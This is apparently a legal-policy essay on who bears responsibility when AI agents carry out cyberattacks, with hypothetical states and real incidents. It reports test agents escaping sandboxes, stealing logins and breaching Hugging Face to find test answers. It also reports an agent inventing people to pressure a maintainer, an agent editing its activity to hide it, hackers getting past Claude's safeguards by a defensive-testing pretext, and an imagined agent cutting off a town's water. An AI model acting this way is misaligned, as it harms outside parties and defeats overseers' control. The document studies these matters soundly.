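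Proving purpose is difficult when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that the law should rely instead on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. A lawyer could accept both this position and Gaeta's, though they seem opposed, because Marques is mostly discussing whether an operation breaks the rule against force, while Gaeta is discussing whose act it was. Marques would also define foreseeable harm broadly, because states know that malware can spread and that others can manipulate AI systems. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might then break the chain of causation.

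Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake in armed conflict breaches the law. Pacholska thinks that a commander who takes every feasible precaution and still attacks civilians by mistake has probably not breached the rule that protects them. Gaeta thinks that a reasonable mistake is no defence under many of the relevant rules. Pacholska gives the example of a base whose automated defences wrongly classify fleeing villagers with machetes as attackers. If human sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire, she sees no breach. If the system fires without confirmation, she thinks the state has breached its duty to verify the target, and that relying on the machine is part of what makes the attack unlawful.

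A state can also break the law before a system does any harm. Boutin points to existing duties to review new weapons and to ensure respect for the law of war. A government may breach those duties when it buys a system without testing whether it can comply with that law.

Automatic retaliation combines most of these problems. Haataja describes an imaginary defensive system, Chaos, that traces an attack to its source and disables the computers there. To stay within the law, Chaos would have to make complicated legal and factual assessments without human help. If its designers relied on the law of countermeasures, it would have to determine, among other things, whether another state was responsible, a question that took investigators of the Polish energy attack months to answer. If Chaos chose the wrong country, the state that switched it on would normally be responsible for the error.

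### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. It banned their accounts and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the hackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases.

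The hackers had got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that this took perhaps four to six human decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up, so the hackers had to check its work.

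The model's 80 to 90% share of the work has little bearing on legal attribution. If Chinese intelligence officers ran the campaign, it was China's act however much the model did. If a private company ran it, attribution would depend on the company's relationship with the government, as in any other case. The few human decisions are better evidence than the thousands of automated steps because they show who was in charge.

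Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. It did not publicly explain what connected the group to the Chinese state, or what "sponsored" meant. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file hashes that would let others search for the same intruders. Because outsiders could not cross-check the accusation, it failed the test that Eichensehr proposes for governments.

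The accusation may still be right. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and what they typed, which most investigators never can. But it also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was capable and that the company was good at catching abuse, and it alone held the main evidence. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but no government seems to have publicly confirmed the attribution.

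Governments have since warned about AI-run attacks without blaming a state for them. On 1 December, Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the American agency had dealt with many intrusions in which attackers used AI-driven tools such as Artex and Cairn. Four days later, the FBI warned of campaigns since October but did not identify anyone responsible, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Because of an executive order, the FBI now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", so searches of official accusations for "AI" may miss some.

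The Polish case may come closest to an official attribution of an AI-assisted operation. AI probably helped write one wiping program, but it is not known to have run the operation.

### What AI does to the forensic clues

Working hours were a clue in the 2014 case against five Chinese officers, but an AI system can run day and night. If it does, the times recorded on the victim's machines no longer show where its operators live. The operators might still approve steps during office hours, but investigators may not be able to tell from the victim's logs which steps a person approved.

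Language errors are disappearing too, because a model can write fluent English for someone who can't. Clumsy English in a fake job offer once gave the recipient some warning and the investigator a clue about the writer's first language. Google has found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to impersonate recruiters and analyse stolen information, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

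Coding style becomes less useful for a similar reason. Two groups that have never met may produce similar programs because they used the same model, so a resemblance may no longer suggest a common author. Models presumably also make it easier to imitate another group's code. The forged header in the 2018 Winter Olympics malware didn't match the rest of the program, but a forger with a good model could rewrite the rest to match.

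The most serious loss may be skill as a clue to who carried out an operation. Skill helped to narrow the list of suspects for Stuxnet to a few governments. In September, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) described Anthropic's report that AI has removed the skill advantage that set state hackers apart. The report's cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. An investigator who saw only their work might well have suspected a state. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered a similar warning that Google gave that month about attackers with few resources. Both companies sell AI and so have a reason to stress its abilities, but the students are a concrete example.

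AI-run intrusions still leave evidence, often a lot of it. In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers carried out with a system named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI has published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical fingerprints for Artex.

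These traces help defenders recognise the tool, but they don't show who was using it. Even an attacker's habits, which American intelligence guidance ranks above every other clue, may now come from the tool and be shared by everyone who uses it. Describing an attacker as "Russian-speaking" has the same limitation, since millions of people outside Russia speak the language and most of those inside it don't work for the government.

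The AI company's own records can replace some of the evidence investigators lose. They may include the hackers' instructions, account details and payments, and can show what a person asked for as well as what the machine did. For Arland, a record of the Borlandian officer's instructions would be better evidence than anything on the wiped server, since it would show who launched the operation and that nobody had asked for the wiping. But hackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such records with a company, and an intelligence service can easily afford the computers.

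## When an AI system does harm that no state directed

An AI system can break into a foreign network without any government having decided that it should. By contrast, a government that sends an AI system to read a neighbouring country's files has at least decided to break into something.

Petrel, an imaginary AI company in Dorland, is testing how well its new agent can hack. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself. This one runs on servers that Petrel rents in Corland, and its task is to retrieve a hidden file from a simulated waterworks. On Monday, after failing to find the file, it gets onto the internet, discovers that a real water company in Arland uses the same control software, and breaks in to look for clues. It uses hacking tools from a public collection of malware. Heron, the group that Borland's intelligence service pays, originally made those tools.

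On Wednesday, Petrel's monitoring software flags odd traffic, but the staff on duty let the test continue. On Friday, the agent tries a command on the water company's pump controllers, and 200,000 people lose water for two days. Nobody at Petrel intended this, no government knew about it, and Borland had no part in it.

### Could this happen?

The hacking is within reach of current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It is the institute's hardest test so far, and the builders left no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives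 the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the results show their skill but not whether a model would attack a real organisation unasked.

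Better evidence on that comes from accidents during similar tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out, according to OpenAI's technical report. They found login details left exposed online and used some of them to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its live systems because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers.

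AISI had an accident of its own later that month, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, this time with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

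AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

Someone had set each of these agents a hacking exercise, and each went beyond the permitted targets in pursuing it. None is known to have shut down a utility. Petrel's accident follows the same pattern with worse consequences.

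### What Arland's investigators would find

Arland's investigators could do careful work and still blame Borland, because the tools on the water company's machines are Heron's and Borland has a history of similar operations against Arland.

Suppose the analysts start with even odds that Heron carried out the attack. Based on past cases, they believe that Heron's tools turn up in 90% of its own attacks and in 10% of everyone else's. Finding the tools raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But if AI agents use whatever tools they find online, Heron's tools will appear in many more attacks by others. If that 10% has risen to 45%, the same discovery supports odds of only 2 to 1, or 67%. Analysts who rely on the old figure will write "very likely" when they should write "likely".

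An agent may also hide its origin without anyone asking it to. AISI's agent sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. When somebody challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator might reasonably take this for a spy service hiding its involvement.

Even clear signs that an AI system did the hacking wouldn't show whether anyone told it to. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British government wrote that the speed and nature of a recent attack on its Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but the government did not name a culprit.

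Searching for an order helps even less. Investigators who find no order from Borland will usually assume that Borland has hidden it well, and they would see the same evidence here, where no order exists. Arland could spy on Borland for years without learning what happened, because the answer is in Petrel's records of what it asked the agent to do and the hosting company's records of where the traffic went.

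Company records settled the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that the AI model involved was "still not known". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

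On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their tests, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files that the company's AI agents had stored in another organisation's account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because an intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI system. OpenAI then publicly confirmed that its models were responsible.

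This took only days because both companies cooperated. Arland would need help from Petrel and the hosting company, or from the governments of Dorland and Corland, and it has no reason yet to suspect anyone in Dorland. Petrel could say nothing and let the records expire.

Complete logs of Petrel's instructions that never mention Arland are good evidence that nobody at Petrel directed the attack. But Petrel holds those logs and has a strong interest in the attack being judged an accident rather than a crime. A government that had used Petrel as a front would also blame a runaway agent. Outside checks help make such evidence credible. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the models had behaved.

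### Articles 4 to 11

Suppose Petrel hands over everything, so the facts are no longer in dispute. Arland's lawyers can then go through the eight rules for deciding when an act counts as a state's own.

Article 4 covers state organs, so it does not cover Petrel, a private company. It would apply if Dorland's government had run the test itself. AISI is part of the British science ministry, so what its AI agents did in July was Britain's act under Gaeta's reasoning about weapons that go wrong, even though nobody there wanted it. The attack on the software project failed, so it probably broke no rule of international law. If it had succeeded and done serious damage, Britain could have been responsible, though the same attack would not have been any state's act if a company had run the test.

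Article 5 applies if a state's law has given a company some public authority. A law requiring Petrel to test its models before release would not be enough, because complying with a regulation isn't exercising public authority. If Dorland had instead given Petrel the power to probe the country's waterworks for weaknesses, and the agent strayed into systems abroad while Petrel was using that power, Arland could argue that Dorland was responsible. Article 7 would then prevent Dorland from objecting that Petrel had exceeded its authority. Article 6 does not apply because no state has lent an organ to another.

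Article 8 covers "a person or group of persons" acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. An AI agent isn't a person, so on the ordinary reading the article applies only to the people behind the agent. Boutin has suggested that software might also qualify, but that reading would not help Arland, because no state instructed, directed or controlled the agent.

The wording would matter little even if a state took over the agent. If Borland's officers had found it loose in the water company's network and given it new commands, those commands would be Borland's conduct under Article 4, and the agent would be a tool. If Borland had hired a contractor to give the commands, the contractor would be a person, so Article 8 would apply as usual.

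Article 9 also refers to persons, and it applies only when the official authorities have collapsed. Article 10 covers only movements that become a government or found a state.

Article 11 covers "conduct" that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. It does not specify who or what must have carried out the conduct, so its wording does not prevent a state from adopting what an AI agent did. Even if a lawyer objected that software does not engage in conduct in the legal sense, a state could adopt Petrel's decision to launch the agent, together with the results. Dorland might do this to keep the peace with a neighbour, or Borland to frighten one.

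If Borland's president falsely announced that Borlandian forces had cut off the water, a court that knew the truth might treat this as a lie about the facts and not as an adoption. If the president instead said that Borland accepted the attack as its own, Borland would probably be responsible for an accident in which it had played no part, while Dorland, where the accident began, would not be responsible.

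### Whom Arland could charge, sanction or sue

Prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a legal person, and they would struggle to charge anyone at Petrel. Hacking offences usually require intention. The main American statute, for example, is largely aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and Petrel's engineers meant to enter only their own simulation. In this scenario, staff saw odd traffic and misjudged it. They would be in a much worse legal position if they had realised on Wednesday that the agent was inside a real waterworks and left it running.

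Sanctions fit no better. Even if a court stretched the word "entity" in the EU's cyber sanctions to cover an AI system, the system would have no assets to freeze and no travel to restrict. Petrel has assets and directors, and the EU can list those who facilitate an attack "by action or omission". However, the Council wrote in a recital to its 2019 Decision that the sanctions should focus on wilful attacks. Listing Petrel for carelessness would invite a lawsuit that the Council might lose.

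Heron's members might be easier to sanction than Petrel, although they are innocent this time. Until Petrel's logs came out, a match with Heron's tools might give a British minister enough grounds to suspect them. The water company could also suffer if Arland's government wrongly blames Borland. If the company's insurance excludes the gravest state-backed operations, the insurer would have an argument for refusing to pay.

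The water company's best hope is probably to sue Petrel for negligence. It would argue that Petrel should have kept the agent off the internet and stopped the test after Wednesday's alert. It might have to sue in Dorland, under Dorland's law, and it would need Petrel's logs to win.

### What Dorland and Corland owed Arland

Neither Dorland nor Corland carried out the attack, but either may have breached its duty of due diligence, depending on what its government knew and could have stopped.

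Suppose Corland's government knows nothing about the connection until Saturday, when Arland traces it to Corland and sends the authorities there the server's address. As with Borland and the hospitals, Corland is probably in breach only if it ignores the message, and it would owe nothing for the water lost before Saturday.

Dorland could have done more than Corland, since it could have ordered Petrel to stop the agent wherever it was running. But nobody had told Dorland's government anything. Petrel's staff had a warning two days before the water stopped, but what a company knows does not count as knowledge held by its government.

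Such a warning is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

Arland could argue that Dorland should have known, because the accidents of 2026 had shown that an AI company's hacking test might go wrong. But knowing that such tests are risky is very different from knowing that one of them threatens a particular waterworks. Arland would do better to rely on the Austrian and Costa Rican view that a state must have some protective measures in place beforehand, and to argue that these should include rules for isolating test agents. The Tallinn experts would probably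 side with Dorland, since on their view a government that asks its AI companies no questions is unlikely to breach this duty.

Suppose that on Saturday the agent is still in the water company's network, Corland isn't answering, and Arland wants to disable the servers itself. Arland could plead necessity without knowing who is responsible, and a city's water supply is clearly an essential interest. But the plea fails if staff can disconnect the controllers and work the pumps by hand.

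Arland must also show that disabling the servers would avert the danger, which may be hard with an AI agent. OpenAI's agents kept stolen logins and other material in an outside organisation's account. OpenAI's staff had reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. If Petrel's agent has similar footholds, disabling one rented server in Corland may harm other customers without averting the danger.

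If Arland disables the servers by wiping them, it may destroy the records that would show what happened and clear Borland. Disconnecting them would protect the waterworks equally well, do less harm to anyone else using them and preserve the evidence.

### Retaliating against the wrong state

So far Arland has avoided its worst possible mistake, which is to act on the first piece of evidence and hit Borland.

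Officials would be under great pressure to choose a culprit quickly. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025, under the name "Robot Insurgency". Players took the parts of senior American security officials. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players wanted a different response for each suspect:

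| If the attacker was | The players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating it as an act of war and moving to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, with China in it |
| A runaway AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks |

The players asked for a much faster way to attribute AI-enabled attacks, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They expected to depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the AI.

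In the second half of the exercise, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise therefore shows how much can depend on attribution, but not whether officials would have reached the right answer on their own. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and people may behave differently in a crisis with real deaths.

Arland's government has no organiser to tell it the answer. Suppose it calls on Borland to stop, receives a denial, and disables Borlandian government servers as a countermeasure. The denial is true, but it sounds no different from a false one, and Borland has no access to the logs that would prove it.

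Once Petrel's records become public, Arland cannot identify a wrongful act by Borland. Borland does pay Heron, but that payment did not cause the water cutoff. In the view of most of the Tallinn experts, Arland has now committed a wrongful act itself. It would have to stop, restore the servers and compensate Borland. If it refused, Borland could take proportionate countermeasures. Necessity would not excuse Arland, because Borland's servers posed no danger to the waterworks.

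Arland, the victim of a private company's accident, is then the only state that has clearly broken international law. If it had expelled three diplomats instead, it would legally owe Borland nothing, though an apology would be wise.

### Does the law need to change?

One answer is that existing law is adequate, because people and companies build and operate every AI system. Marques concludes that AI creates no legal vacuum, and would judge states by whether the harm was foreseeable. A court could apply similar reasoning to Petrel, whose staff chose the task, built the test environment and ignored the alert.

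A lawsuit against Petrel may be worth very little if Petrel goes bankrupt, and Arland still has no claim against a state that knew nothing. Defenders of the present law can reply that states have never had to compensate others for everything their companies do. That is a good reply for Petrel's accident, but it would be less convincing if the agent had come from a free model that strangers had copied and altered many times, because Arland might never find out who was responsible.

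A treaty could instead make the developer's state strictly liable, as launching states are for their satellites. Dorland would have to pay for the damage in Arland even though it knew nothing about the test, which would give it a strong reason to inspect Petrel's test environment. But an AI system is harder to assign to a country than a satellite is. Petrel may have built its agent on a model from one state, trained it in a second and run it in a third. Under space law, each state involved in a joint launch, even one that only provides the territory, can be liable for the whole loss. If the treaty copied that rule, Corland might owe the full amount because a company there rented out servers.

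Under strict liability, Arland wouldn't have to prove fault, but it would still have to identify the agent. Canada knew whose satellite had fallen on it in 1978, whereas Arland thinks that Heron cut off its water and so wouldn't send Dorland a claim. Liability would also give Dorland a new reason to keep quiet. The few states with leading AI companies would have to accept a treaty under which they paid most of the compensation. A narrower version, in which developers carry compulsory insurance and the state pays what the insurance doesn't cover, might have a better chance of being adopted.

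Another proposal is to change the attribution rules. Chen and colleagues note that some scholars and practitioners think deciding who should be held responsible may take more than identifying the individual perpetrators. States could agree, for instance, to presume that an attack is the act of the state whose territory or known tools the attacker used, unless that state proves otherwise. This would make it harder for a government to pass off a real operation as an AI accident. But in this case the presumption would condemn Corland because of the servers or Borland because of the tools, and Borland could hardly prove that it had never given an order. Petrel's accident illustrates why the International Court refused to presume guilt from control of territory in the *Corfu Channel* case.

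A presumption about evidence would be safer. If Dorland could obtain Petrel's logs and refused to produce them, a court could infer that they would damage Dorland's case, for instance by showing that officials had known about the escape. Dorland could easily defeat the inference by handing over the logs. But it might have an innocent reason for refusing, such as protecting Petrel's other customers. The International Court has also been reluctant to penalise states for secrecy, as when Britain withheld naval orders and Serbia blacked out parts of its records.

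The last option is to make AI developers report incidents and keep logs. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree on during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
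- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail is the most relevant to Arland's problem, but the announcement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or mention keeping logs. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A separate British bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It concerns essential services, data centres and IT providers, and nothing in the announcement suggests the bill would cover a developer whose own agent attacks somebody else.

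Developers and governments have reasons to resist a duty to keep logs. The logs may contain customers' secrets, and an intelligence service that uses a commercial model would not want a company to hold a complete record of its work. Sealing the logs so that only a court could open them would partly address this concern. An agent might also tamper with its own logs, as AISI's agent did with its public activity, so developers would have to store them where agents could not reach them. People who run copied models on their own computers would ignore the duty.

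Even so, this proposal seems the most useful of the four to adopt first. Arland's worst mistake came from missing evidence, which no rule on liability or attribution would have supplied. Logs would also help the water company in its lawsuit, and prompt reports would make it harder for Dorland to claim ignorance.

A duty to report depends on somebody recognising what has happened. OpenAI did not link its tests to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it had ended, although the company had seen the first alert in June. At Petrel, the alert came on Wednesday. If its staff had understood it and been required to report within 24 hours, Dorland would have known by Thursday, a day before the pumps stopped.
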